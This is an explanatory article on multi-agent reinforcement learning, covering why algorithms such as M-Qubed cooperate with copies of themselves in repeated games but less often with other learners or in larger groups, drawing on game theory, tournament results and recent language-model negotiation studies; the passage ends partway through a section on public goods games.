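# Why learning agents that cooperate in pairs can fail to cooperate among many learners

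## What does it mean to cooperate with one partner but not with many?

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that adapt to one another as they act. An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives payoffs for them, most often a computer program. A learner is an agent that changes its strategy in response to the payoffs and behaviour it observes. Researchers commonly study learners in repeated games, where the same agents face the same choice many times. Repetition gives a learner time to learn, and it also means that how a learner acts now affects how the others treat it later.

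Some learners come to cooperate when they play a repeated game against a copy of themselves, but not when they play with others. *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005) describes an early case, an algorithm called M-Qubed that learned to cooperate with its copy in several games where older algorithms did not. Crandall and Goodrich acknowledged at the end of the paper that M-Qubed could not do the same with many other learners. This limitation can mean more than one thing, and distinguishing the meanings requires some terms from game theory.

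*A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses "self-play" for an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Crandall and Goodrich meant only play between copies, where two learners run the same algorithm, ordinarily with the same settings, and each learns from its own payoffs.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual test of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same moment and without consulting each other. Crandall and Goodrich used the following payoffs, with the player's own payoff first and its partner's second.

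| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its partner cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If its partner defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A player that considers only the current round therefore defects whatever it expects its partner to do, and two such players get 1 each when they could have had 3. A social dilemma is any game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

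Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for the prisoner's dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In early 1950, at the RAND Corporation, they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row to see whether people would settle on what is now called a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In a single round, the only such outcome is mutual defection, but the two colleagues did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, distinguished a game with a fixed number of rounds from one in which another round is always possible. For the open-ended game, he described a strategy now known as grim, in which a player cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever.

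In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule for choosing each move based on earlier ones. A best response is the strategy that earns most against the others' current strategies. Defecting is the best response to a partner that always defects, but cooperating can be the best response to a partner that plays grim. If *p* is the chance that another round follows, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − *p*) in expectation, while defecting at once earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when *p* is one half or more. The same comparison applies if a player waits a few rounds before defecting. So with these payoffs and *p* in that range, two players that both follow grim are at a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

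How far this generalises depends on what a player can get without any help. A player's minimax value is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, using any strategy, including those that pick actions at random with fixed probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma this value is 1, because a player that always defects gets at least 1, and no strategy gets more against a partner that always defects.

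The general result is the folk theorem. It applies to any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by mixing the game's outcomes over time and that gives each player at least its minimax value. If the players weigh future rounds almost as heavily as the present one, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields that pair. In the prisoner's dilemma, the qualifying pairs include 3 each, 1 each, and every equal pair in between. The theorem also extends to games with more than two players.

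The folk theorem establishes that cooperation can be stable once the players have the right strategies. It does not single out one equilibrium among infinitely many, or explain how learners that start out knowing nothing about each other could reach one. Michael Littman and Peter Stone had already found a way to calculate one equilibrium with attractive payoffs for both players, but Crandall and Goodrich remarked that how a learner could come to play it was unknown.

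### Security and compromise

Most learning algorithms of the time sought a best response to the partner's current behavior. Two such learners often converge to an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma gives them a payoff of 1 each. Crandall and Goodrich thought this was the wrong goal for a repeated game and proposed two properties that a learner should have at minimum.

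The first is security, which means that a learner does not learn strategies whose expected average payoff falls below its minimax value. Security alone is easy to achieve, since a learner can always play its minimax strategy, but in the prisoner's dilemma that means always defecting.

The other property, cooperation and compromise, has two parts. The first is influence. If some sequence of actions would lead the partner to adopt a strategy against which the learner can earn more than its minimax value, and would keep the partner there as long as the learner continues to play suitably, a learner with influence plays such a sequence and then takes the higher payoff. The second part, compromise, means that others can influence the learner in the same way in any game that is not purely competitive. Self-play requires both parts, because a learner that cannot be influenced by others cannot be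 influenced by its own copy.

Taken literally, influence is a very strong requirement. An agent would have to know how its partner would react to every course of action, and Crandall and Goodrich conceded that this might be impractical without omniscience. They required influence only with "a large class of learning agents in a large class of games". The requirement is also weak in one respect, because any gain over the minimax value satisfies it, however small. Crandall acknowledged this in his doctoral dissertation, *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games* (2005), and proposed treating influence as a matter of degree.

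In the game of Chicken, a learner can have security without compromise. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, they get 3 each; if one goes straight, that driver gets 3.5 and the other gets 2; if both go straight, they get 1 each. The minimax value is 2, which a driver can secure by always swerving. Against a partner that always goes straight, the learner's best response is to swerve. This earns it 2, so it is secure, but neither driver has compromised. A compromise would be for both to swerve, each giving up its favourite result of 3.5 for a payoff of 3, which is still well above 2.

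Mutual swerving is one of many possible bargains. Crandall considers a row player that goes straight every fifth round while its partner keeps swerving. The row player then averages 3.1 and its partner 2.8, both still above the minimax value. Whether the row player should try this depends on whether its partner will tolerate it, which depends on how the partner learns.

In other games, a fair compromise requires the players to take turns. Shapley's game has the structure of rock-paper-scissors, except that the winner gets 1 while a loser gets 0, and both players get 0 in a tie. Players who choose at random each win a third of the rounds and so average 1/3, which is also the minimax value. If they take turns winning instead, no round is tied and each averages 1/2. To do this, each player must deliberately lose every second round, which is worthwhile only if the partner does the same.

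Six years later the same authors made the idea of degree exact. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, renamed the minimax value the maximin value and compared a learner's average payoff with two reference points. One is this guaranteed value. The other is the Nash bargaining solution, the attainable result at which the product of the players' gains over their guaranteed values is largest. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

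(average payoff − maximin value + 1) / (bargaining payoff − maximin value + 1).

In the prisoner's dilemma, dividing the 2005 payoffs by five gives a maximin value of 0.2 and a bargaining payoff of 0.6. Mutual cooperation therefore scores 1, and mutual defection scores 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The definition of cooperation was also changed to specify a set of partners, so that a learner counts as cooperative only with respect to the algorithms in that set. This was a sensible fix, because Crandall had already noted, citing earlier work, that only an omniscient learner could have the cooperation and compromise property with every possible partner.

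### What the 2005 admission covers

Crandall and Goodrich found that none of eight existing algorithms was both secure and able to cooperate and compromise, even though they judged cooperation and compromise only by self-play. They designed M-Qubed, which estimates the long-run value of its actions from experience, to do both. It could observe every player's actions but only its own payoffs, so it could not know in advance whether a game was purely competitive or offered gains from cooperation. They proved that M-Qubed is secure in the long run whatever its partner does, but their evidence that it cooperates and compromises came from experiments in which it played a copy of itself. Crandall reports that in the prisoner's dilemma, the two copies settled on permanent cooperation in 48 of 50 trials.

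M-Qubed was thus proven secure against all partners, but the evidence that it cooperates came from play with only one. At the end of the paper, Crandall and Goodrich named two weaknesses in its play with other partners. More intelligent agents can bully M-Qubed, as a driver who never swerves bullies the other driver in Chicken, although M-Qubed still gets its minimax value. M-Qubed also lacks the cooperation and compromise property when "associating with many other learners".

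They suggested reputation and teaching as remedies. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that affects how others treat it. A teacher is an agent that rewards and punishes its partner so that cooperating becomes the partner's best response. SPaM, an algorithm in an appendix to Crandall's dissertation, is a first attempt at a teacher.

The words "many other learners" probably refer to a list of algorithms that M-Qubed might meet one at a time, though they could also refer to a group that plays together. Every experiment in the 2005 paper had two players, and the stated hope was for algorithms that compromise "with a larger class of learners", which suggests more kinds of algorithms rather than more players. For his dissertation, Crandall paired M-Qubed with three other algorithms in turn, and he concluded that it struggles to find compromises with "other kinds of learning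 agents" in some games. The 2011 follow-up extended the list to sixteen other algorithms, again in two-player games.

Crandall also tried a game with more than two players, and the result does not fit well with an explanation based on the number of players. Three copies of M-Qubed each chose one of three amounts to give to the group, and in almost all trials all three learned to give everything. Performance fell slightly as the number of possible amounts rose towards six. However, three players is a very small group, and Crandall and Goodrich later cautioned that M-Qubed does not necessarily scale well to games with more players.

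Moving from one partner to many can therefore involve any of three changes, and it is easy to confuse them.

- **A partner that learns differently.** M-Qubed plays a long prisoner's dilemma with an ordinary Q-learner, an older and simpler algorithm, and meets nobody else. Play of this kind, between agents that use different algorithms or trained separately, is cross-play.
- **Partners that change from one encounter to the next.** A hundred copies of one algorithm play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and a lottery assigns new pairs after every round. An encounter is one meeting of two agents, and it may last a single round or many.
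- **Many partners acting at once.** Ten learners decide at the same moment how much to pay into a common fund, and each one's return depends on what all ten have paid. This is a group game, which needs at least three agents.

In the three-player experiment, every player ran the same algorithm and none left, so only the number of players changed. The pairings with other algorithms changed only the kind of learner. Crandall left changing partners as a separate problem for future work. He observed that researchers who studied games with changing partners typically assumed that an agent's actions don't affect what others do later, especially when the same two agents are unlikely to meet again. He thought this assumption was unsafe because future partners may be watching.

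An experiment can also make two of the changes at once. In one set of tournaments, Crandall and Goodrich filled a population with agents running seventeen different algorithms and drew new pairs at random in each generation, so both the partner and its way of learning could change. But each pairing lasted 300,000 rounds, and they chose settings that would let every algorithm settle long before the end. The tournaments are therefore good evidence about unfamiliar partners, but they provide little evidence about partners who leave before anyone has learned much, and none about games with more than two players.

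## Why does a learner that cooperates with its copy fail with other kinds of learner?

M-Qubed cooperates with its copy largely because both start with the same high estimates of what they can earn and lower them at about the same speed. A partner that learns by another rule may not do either. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is simple enough to show this step by step.

### How M-Qubed chooses its moves

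M-Qubed is a reinforcement learner, so it keeps a numerical estimate of each action's long-run value and corrects the estimate after each payoff. The estimates depend on the learner's current state, which Crandall and Goodrich define as what both players did in the previous round. The prisoner's dilemma has four states: both players cooperated, both defected, only the learner cooperated, or only its partner did. With two actions in each state, M-Qubed keeps eight estimates.

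This memory lets M-Qubed detect that defecting now leads to a state in which its partner is likely to defect next. A learner without it would have only one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, and defecting gives a higher reward in any single round.

Future payoffs count at a discount. In 2005 Crandall and Goodrich used a discount factor of 0.95, so that a payoff one round ahead counts for 95% of the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds ahead for about 90%, and so on. A constant payoff of *r* per round is then worth *r*/(1 − 0.95), or 20*r*. Lasting mutual cooperation is worth 60, and the minimax value of 1 is worth 20. After each round, M-Qubed corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

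new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × (payoff + 0.95 × value of the next state)

The value of the next state is the average of the two estimates there, weighted by how likely M-Qubed is to choose each action.

All eight estimates start at 5/0.05 = 100, which is what a player would earn by exploiting a cooperative partner forever. Crandall and Goodrich call this optimism. Each disappointing payoff lowers the estimate for the action that produced it, and M-Qubed then turns to whichever action has the higher estimate. This way it tries everything with little random play, which it adds only if it has not recently visited the state with the highest estimate.

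The remaining component limits losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-Qubed's minimax strategy is to defect every time, and the 2005 version does this when no estimate in the current state exceeds 20. But the estimates can be badly wrong while a partner is still learning, so M-Qubed also tracks its average payoff. It relies more on this average if acting on the estimates has earned it less than the minimax value.

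The 2011 version of M-Qubed is stricter. It adds up the amount by which its payoffs fall short of the minimax value, and once this total reaches a fixed limit, it plays the minimax strategy for the rest of the game. With Crandall and Goodrich's settings and payoffs between 0 and 1, the limit in the prisoner's dilemma is between 200 and 400. Cooperating with a defector adds 0.2 to the total each round, so M-Qubed reaches the limit after 1,000 to 2,000 such rounds. From then on it defects, even if its partner would later have learned to cooperate. Crandall and Goodrich accepted this in exchange for security.

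### Why two copies can settle on cooperation

The table shows how each payoff changes an estimate of 100 when the value of the next state is also 100. It also shows the level the estimate would approach if the same payoff continued indefinitely.

| Payoff | Estimate after one update | Level if the payoff continues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 60 |
| 1 | 99.6 | 20 |
| 0 | 99.5 | 0 |

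If one copy defects while the other cooperates, the defector's estimate stays at 100, but the cooperator's falls faster than under any other outcome. The cooperator therefore soon changes its action, so neither copy can exploit the other for long. Mutual defection also lowers both copies' estimates, though more slowly.

Two players can earn at most 6 between them in any round, so the long-run values of their play cannot add up to more than 6/0.05 = 120. While both copies hold estimates above 60, no pattern of play can match the estimates of both, so at least one gets less than it estimated and keeps changing its behaviour. When both sets of estimates have fallen to about 60, they match the value of mutual cooperation. The estimates for cooperating then stop falling, and both players can keep cooperating. Taking turns to exploit each other would be worth only about 51 to the player that exploits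 first and 49 to the other, so estimates falling from 100 reach the value of mutual cooperation sooner.

This resting point also requires that defecting not look better. A player that defects once from mutual cooperation gets 5, plus 0.95 times the value of the state that follows. This total is below 60, the value of continued cooperation, only if that state is worth less than 57.9. If both players then defected for one round before returning to cooperation, the state would be worth 58, and a single defection would be slightly better than cooperating. Two rounds of mutual defection would be enough to deter it. So cooperation between copies also depends on what they have learned to do after a defection.

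M-Qubed works in self-play across games with quite different structures. In 2005 two copies learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, to swerve in Chicken and to take turns winning in Shapley's game. In Stag Hunt, the players do best if both take a risky action but lose heavily if only one of them does. The copies learned to take the risk and got 4 each, while the other algorithms typically settled for the safe outcome of 2 each. The 2011 experiments compared M-Qubed with four other algorithms in ten games. Its average score was close to 1, the level of the Nash bargaining solution, in every game except the Offset Game, where only one player can score in any round and the fair solution is to alternate. M-Qubed learned to alternate when Crandall and Goodrich gave it a longer memory.

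Crandall and Goodrich also removed or altered parts of the algorithm to see which mattered. The variant that started with random estimates instead of the highest possible ones did worst of the five they tried, and the difference from the full algorithm was statistically significant. Removing or altering just the minimax strategy, the constant learning rate or the rule for ending exploration made no noticeable difference to self-play in games that allow gains from cooperation. They cautioned against giving these last results much weight, because copies have similar settings.

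### When the partner starts by defecting

Suppose M-Qubed meets a partner that defects from the start. M-Qubed gets 0 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, so every estimate it can update falls. Play moves only between the two states, out of four, in which the partner has just defected. If the four estimates for those states fall roughly together, they pass 60 after about 480 rounds. Because mutual cooperation has never occurred, they keep falling towards 20, where M-Qubed defects.

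M-Qubed's estimates for the state of mutual cooperation are still at 100 at this point, since it has had no experience that would correct them. But it cannot get to that state alone. If the partner now tries cooperating, it earns 0 because M-Qubed is defecting, which gives it a reason to stop. Each learner formed its view of cooperation while the other was not cooperating, and acting on that view helps keep the other's view from changing.

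Many ordinary learners start this way. A learner that keeps no memory of earlier rounds and compares only the rewards from each action finds that defecting gives a higher reward, whatever M-Qubed does. It cannot detect that its own defections make M-Qubed less likely to cooperate.

The difficulty was known before M-Qubed. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, paired various Q-learners, an older kind of reinforcement learner, either with each other or with tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. All the Q-learners found the best way to play with tit-for-tat, but they had trouble when both players were learning.

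With the payoffs and discount factor that Crandall and Goodrich later used, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate. Always cooperating is worth 60, always defecting is worth 24, and alternating between the two is worth about 51. Tit-for-tat never changes its rule, so a learner that tries each option for long enough will find this out. Another learner, however, changes its behaviour as it learns. Sandholm and Crites also pointed out that their learners began with no built-in policy that favoured cooperation, whereas M-Qubed's optimism gives it something close to such a policy. Two learners may therefore fail to cooperate even when both are able to, and one may need to keep its strategy fixed while the other learns.

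The learners that did best in these experiments had longer memories, used simple tables of estimates and explored for longer. In the 2005 results, however, a Q-learner that stopped exploring earned more in self-play than one that explored forever. Both findings can hold if exploration should last a long time but eventually end, so that the partner has stable behaviour to learn from.

### Satisficing learners

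A simpler algorithm shows the importance of timing more clearly. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2008) studied the S-algorithm, a learner that only looks for a payoff that is good enough. It stores a single number, its aspiration. If its last payoff was at least as high as its aspiration, it repeats its action, and otherwise it picks an action at random. The aspiration then moves a small step, typically 1% of the way, towards that payoff. Crandall and Goodrich remarked that M-Qubed is a more complicated version of this algorithm.

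Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma of 2005 start with an aspiration of 5. Mutual cooperation can satisfy them both only once both aspirations have fallen to 3 or less. If either player's aspiration falls to 1 or below, defecting always satisfies that player, who then has no reason to try anything else. While both aspirations are above 1 and no higher than 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, and once they reach it by chance, they keep cooperating. Two copies that start together and adjust slowly have a good chance of being in this range at the same time.

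While the learner tries actions at random against a partner that always defects, it earns an average of 0.5 per round. The learner's aspiration would fall from 5 to below 3 after about 60 rounds and below 1 after about 220. From then on, the payoff from defecting is enough to satisfy it. A partner that is uncooperative for the first 220 rounds can therefore prevent an agreement that the partner itself might have accepted later.

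Copies of the S-algorithm can fail for the same reason. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, Crandall and Goodrich had each copy estimate its highest possible payoff during an observation period of random length, then use that estimate as its initial aspiration. The average payoff fell to about 0.85, compared with 1 for full cooperation. They attributed the loss to the copies' aspirations no longer being similar enough.

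Starting both learners with the same high aspiration does not help in every game either. In the asymmetric Security Game, the best compromise pays the row player 100 and the column player 75, but the row player also has a safe action that never pays less than 88. If both aspirations start at 100 and fall together, the row player's reaches 88 while the column player's is still above 75. The row player can then settle for the safe action before the column player would accept the compromise.

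Crandall and Goodrich addressed this with SALT, a version of the S-algorithm that occasionally resets its aspiration and learns which resets increase its payoff. Cooperation between copies then depended much less on where they started, but the improvement with other kinds of learner was smaller. In randomly generated games with five actions, SALT's average payoff reached that of the bargaining solution when it played with the S-algorithm, but fell short with three other algorithms. One of these, Exp3, is a "no-regret" algorithm, designed to do as well as the best single action would have done against the partner's observed moves. In a population of Exp3 agents, SALT agents could establish themselves only if at least 10.16% of their encounters were with each other. A cooperative learner therefore gains much of its advantage from meeting others like itself.

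### M-Qubed in the tournaments

Crandall and Goodrich entered seventeen algorithms from different schools of thought in their 2011 tournaments, including M-Qubed, the S-algorithm, fictitious play, several reinforcement learners and several no-regret algorithms. Fictitious play counts how often its partner has taken each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. In each game, every algorithm played 300,000 rounds with each of the seventeen, including a copy of itself. Crandall and Goodrich repeated the tournament 50 times.

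The evolutionary tournaments ran for 1,000 generations. Pairs changed with each generation, and an algorithm's share of the population grew or shrank according to its average payoff. The table shows M-Qubed's results in seven of the twelve games, where all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

| Game | M-Qubed's rank and average payoff | Best of the others | Largest share after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
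| Prisoner's dilemma | 1st, 0.301 | Sarsa, 0.297 | S-algorithm, 98.6% |
| Shapley's game | 1st, 0.551 | GIGA-WoLF, 0.496 | M-Qubed, 100% |
| Stag Hunt | 3rd, 0.620 | S-algorithm, 0.679 | S-algorithm, 66.3% |
| Chicken | 8th, 0.763 | S-algorithm, 0.920 | S-algorithm, 64.1% |
| Offset Game | 9th, 0.163 | Fictitious play, 0.447 | Fictitious play, 100% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 10th, 0.800 | Hyper-Q, 0.941 | Hyper-Q, 97.2% |
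| Coordination Game | 11th, 0.666 | Fictitious play, 0.938 | Fictitious play, 100% |

M-Qubed won the prisoner's dilemma with an average score of only 0.301, in a game where players score 0.6 each for mutual cooperation and 0.2 each for mutual defection. That average covers seventeen pairings, including one with its own copy. If the copies cooperated and scored about 0.6, M-Qubed averaged about (17 × 0.301 − 0.6) / 16 ≈ 0.28 in the other sixteen, which is only about a fifth of the way from the mutual-defection score to the mutual-cooperation score.

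M-Qubed could have averaged about 0.28 by cooperating with only a few partners. Full cooperation with its copy and three other algorithms, and permanent mutual defection with the remaining thirteen, would have given it an average of 0.294. Some of its earnings could also have come from exploiting a partner, which pays 1 a round. Crandall and Goodrich report the prisoner's dilemma result only as an average over partners, so the split is unknown. Over all twelve games, M-Qubed did well with two algorithms that also remember the last joint action: Sarsa, the standard reinforcement learner on which M-Qubed builds, and CoLF, which was designed for social dilemmas.

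M-Qubed could not have done better with some of the sixteen. Fictitious play treats its partner's behaviour as a fixed set of frequencies, and in the prisoner's dilemma defection is the best response to any frequencies. Fictitious play will therefore defect however M-Qubed behaves, so M-Qubed can get at most 0.2 from it. The no-regret algorithms in the tournament have a similar effect because they also learn to defect in this game. Part of the gap between 0.6 and 0.28 thus reflects the partners that Crandall and Goodrich chose. A tournament with more algorithms capable of cooperating might have produced a higher figure, and would have better tested whether M-Qubed can find an agreement where one exists.

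M-Qubed shows a different weakness in the Coordination Game and Battle of the Sexes, where it gives in to partners that insist on their preferred outcome. In the Coordination Game, the players get nothing unless they match, and each prefers a different match. One match pays the row player 1 and the column player 0.5, and the other reverses these payoffs, so alternating would give each an average of 0.75. M-Qubed got 0.666, while fictitious play got 0.938, close to the 1 it would get from its preferred match in every round. Crandall and Goodrich observed that the more successful algorithms in both games kept playing the action with their highest possible payoff, much as the fixed strategy Bully does by design. Giving in is M-Qubed's best response to such a partner.

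The two players still cooperate in the sense that they reach an agreement, and M-Qubed's payoff of 0.5 is more than the 0.33 it could guarantee itself. But M-Qubed gets the smaller share. The openness that lets it reach a compromise with its copy also makes it easy to exploit when its partner refuses to compromise.

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-Qubed did much worse with other algorithms than with its own copy, but it was still the most successful entrant overall. Its average over all twelve games was 0.616, ahead of Sarsa with 0.600 and CoLF with 0.586, and it earned more with thirteen of the sixteen other algorithms than those algorithms earned with their own copies. This success is consistent with the loss of cooperation because it is relative to M-Qubed's rivals, most of which cooperate with hardly anyone, and not to M-Qubed's own results in self-play.

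Optimism also contributed to this success. In random games that offered gains from cooperation, a version of M-Qubed without optimism would have had an average population share near zero. But optimism was a handicap in purely competitive games, where players gain nothing by compromising.

The evolutionary results need some care as evidence of which learner is best. In random games of conflicting interest, M-Qubed took over the entire population, but in the prisoner's dilemma it ended with 1.4%, although it had scored higher than the S-algorithm in the round-robin. As other algorithms die out, a learner's score depends increasingly on how it does against the survivors, and differences compound. Over 1,000 generations, a payoff advantage of less than half a percent per generation is enough to turn equal shares into 98.6% and 1.4%, so the two algorithms must have earned almost the same. Selection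 also changes the problem, since a population with one surviving algorithm is back to self-play.

### Different ideas of a fair compromise

Two learners can also fail to cooperate when both want a fair agreement but have learned different ideas of what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this normative disagreement. The paper points out that the problem doesn't show up in the usual test games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate.

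Their main example is an asymmetric version of a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert.

| | Partner chooses Bach | Partner chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player gains by breaking an agreement, but the players have to choose which agreement to make. Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky gives more to the player who is worse off, 2 against 1. Choosing by a coin toss that both players can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. These payoffs have the highest product, so the coin toss is the Nash bargaining solution. Each choice follows from a reasonable principle, and none of these principles depends on which player is the row player and which is the column player.

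If one learner maximises the total payoff and the other protects the worse-off player, they go to different concerts and both get 0. This can happen even when each gives something up for the other. Suppose the row player has learned to protect the worse-off player, so it chooses Stravinsky and gives up its chance of 4. The column player has learned to maximise the total, so it chooses Bach and is willing to accept 1 when it might have had 2.

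Agreement is easier in a symmetric game, because every impartial principle leads to a fair coin toss, provided that the players can observe the same coin. In an asymmetric game, impartial principles can rule out some plainly unreasonable agreements, but may leave several that different people would defend.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) had identified this limit in their own method in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Their agent extends tit-for-tat to games in which cooperation takes a long sequence of moves and no single move can be labelled as cooperating. In training, it learns one policy that maximises the two players' total payoff and another that maximises only its own. In play, it follows the cooperative policy and tracks how much its partner has gained by departing from that policy. When the gain passes a threshold, the agent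 switches to the selfish policy for long enough to make the departure unprofitable, then returns to cooperation.

The agent responds to gains rather than particular moves, so it tolerates a partner that reaches the same cooperative result through different moves. But the method assumes that all cooperative policies are interchangeable and divide the gains in the same way. If they are not, the players must also agree on how to cooperate and how to split the gains, a problem Lerer and Peysakhovich noted but left open.

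Stastny and colleagues tested what happens without that assumption. They used a version of this agent that can aim at any chosen principle of fairness, and LOLA, an algorithm that takes account of how its moves change what its partner learns. They trained agents in two social dilemmas and two asymmetric bargaining games, then compared pairs that had trained together with pairs that had trained separately. Their measure of success was lenient, because a pair got the full score if its result was the best by any one of the principles they considered.

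In the two social dilemmas, agents that had trained separately typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, performance fell slightly when both agents had trained on the same principle of fairness, and sharply when they had trained on different ones. LOLA has no explicit principle of fairness, but separate training runs in Bach or Stravinsky still arrived at different agreements. Agents succeeded with the partners they had trained with, but some failed with partners from other LOLA runs.

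Punishment can make matters worse. In a more complex game in which players collect coins on a grid, the version of tit-for-tat punished a partner that was pursuing an impartial principle, because it mistook some of the partner's moves for defection. In Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, it did not count the disagreement as defection and had no other way to respond to it.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose an agent that accepts several principles. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again at random from its own list, and it punishes only behaviour that no accepted principle explains. With such agents, coordination in Bach or Stravinsky failed only when the two players' lists had no principle in common. But an agent that accepts either of two principles will end up following whichever its partner insists on. M-Qubed had the same problem in the Coordination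 Game, and Stastny and colleagues argue that the conflict between being flexible and being hard to exploit is fundamental. Their agents also knew each other's payoffs, which makes a principle easier to recognise than in many real negotiations.

### How general is the loss?

In more recent experiments, agents form separate conventions even where their interests do not conflict. *ConventionPlay* (2026) measures how well each agent in a training population does with every other. The agents form clusters that cooperate internally but not with outsiders. Each cluster follows its own convention, and some conventions yield much higher returns than others. The paper's proposed agent tests whether its partner can adapt. If so, it keeps signalling a better convention instead of immediately conforming to the partner's initial behaviour. It did as well as the comparison methods with partners that could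 not change, and better with partners that could.

Some separately trained agents are compatible. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), agents from five separate training runs drove about as successfully and realistically with partners from other runs as with partners from their own. This may be because the streets, and what the agents retain from driving in their first city, allow few alternative conventions. Whether separately trained agents become incompatible depends on how many good solutions the task allows and whether something the agents share leads them to the same one.

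People bring shared norms of this sort to a negotiation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), human players generally offered one chip for each chip they asked for, even though their reputations were hardly at stake. Some agents built on the language model GPT-4o offered more chips than they requested, and other language-model agents readily accepted. Agents that used Bayesian statistics had many proposals rejected but still gained the most. The study leaves open whether people would keep following the norm of equal exchange when dealing with machines that do not share it.

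A copy is not always the best partner. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of language models negotiated over a shared stock of resources. Each model had private projects to supply and could send up to five messages a round, for four rounds. If the two together took more of any resource than the stock contained, both got nothing for that round. The models did not retrain between games, so they could adapt only within the conversation.

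When the two sides' goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 mini obtained 79.8% of the best possible joint reward, while two copies of GPT-5 mini obtained 68.2% and two copies of Sonnet 63.7%. GPT-5 mini paired with Qwen 3.5 Flash also did better than either model did with its copy, but Qwen paired with Sonnet only matched two copies of Sonnet. The advantage of mixed pairs shrank as the goals became more compatible, and the stronger model began to do worse with a weaker partner than with its copy. With moderate conflict, GPT-5 mini and Qwen obtained 77.4%, compared with 85.6% for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

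Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict. When the conflict was strongest, Sonnet paired with GPT-5 mini overdrew the stock in 10.6% of rounds, less than half as often as two copies of GPT-5 mini did. But the mixed pair found the best joint plan slightly less often, in 34.4% of rounds against 38.4%. Copies may be more inclined to reach for the same things at the same time. They can also share bad habits, and a common failure in these negotiations was settling for an equal split when an unequal one would have earned more in total.

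## Why is cooperation harder to sustain when many learners play at once?

In a group game, a learner takes one action per round, and that action affects every other player. It cannot cooperate with some and defect against others, as it could if it played each separately. Researchers can calculate how much this limitation matters as the group grows by using the linear public goods game, a standard model of cooperation in groups.

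### The public goods game

Each of *N* players has one unit per round and either keeps it or puts it into a common fund. The fund multiplies every contribution by *r*, a number between 1 and *N*, and all players share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. If *k* players contribute, each player receives *rk*/*N*, and those who didn't contribute also keep their unit.

Each contribution makes the group richer because *r* is greater than 1, but it makes the contributor poorer because *r* is less than *N*. The game is therefore a social dilemma for any number of players, though its payoffs depend on how many there are. The table uses *r* = 1.6.

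| | Two players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|
| What a contributor gets back from its own unit | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Net cost of contributing | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Payoff to each if all contribute | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Payoff to each if nobody contributes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Payoff to a single defector among contributors | 1.80 | 2.44 |

Full cooperation is worth the same in both groups, but defecting is much more tempting in the larger one. A group of ten can still sustain cooperation in theory. If everyone plays grim, meaning that each player stops contributing for good once anyone defects, contributing is a best response when *p*, the chance of another round, is at least (*N* − *r*)/(*r*(*N* − 1)). With *r* = 1.6, this minimum is 0.25 for two players and 0.58 for ten, and it never exceeds 0.625 however large the group. M-Qubed's discount factor of 0.95 is far higher, so temptation alone cannot explain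 why patient learners would fail in a large group.

The comparison also assumes that *r* stays the same as players join. If *r* rose to 8 for ten players, a contributor would again get back 0.80 of its unit, each player would earn 8 from full cooperation, and the required *p* would fall to about 0.03. Writing free software is closer to this case, since one more user takes nothing from the others. Adding players makes the dilemma worse when they have to divide a benefit of fixed size.

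### Punishment without a target

Reciprocity deters defection in a pair because the partner's response harms only the defector. Suppose instead that nine of ten players contribute and one does not. The defector earns 2.44 and the others 1.44. If one contributor withholds its unit in response, the defector loses 0.16, and so does each of the eight remaining contributors. Only a ninth of the harm falls on the original defector. The punisher also gains 0.84 by keeping its unit, so it looks like a second defector to the rest of the group.

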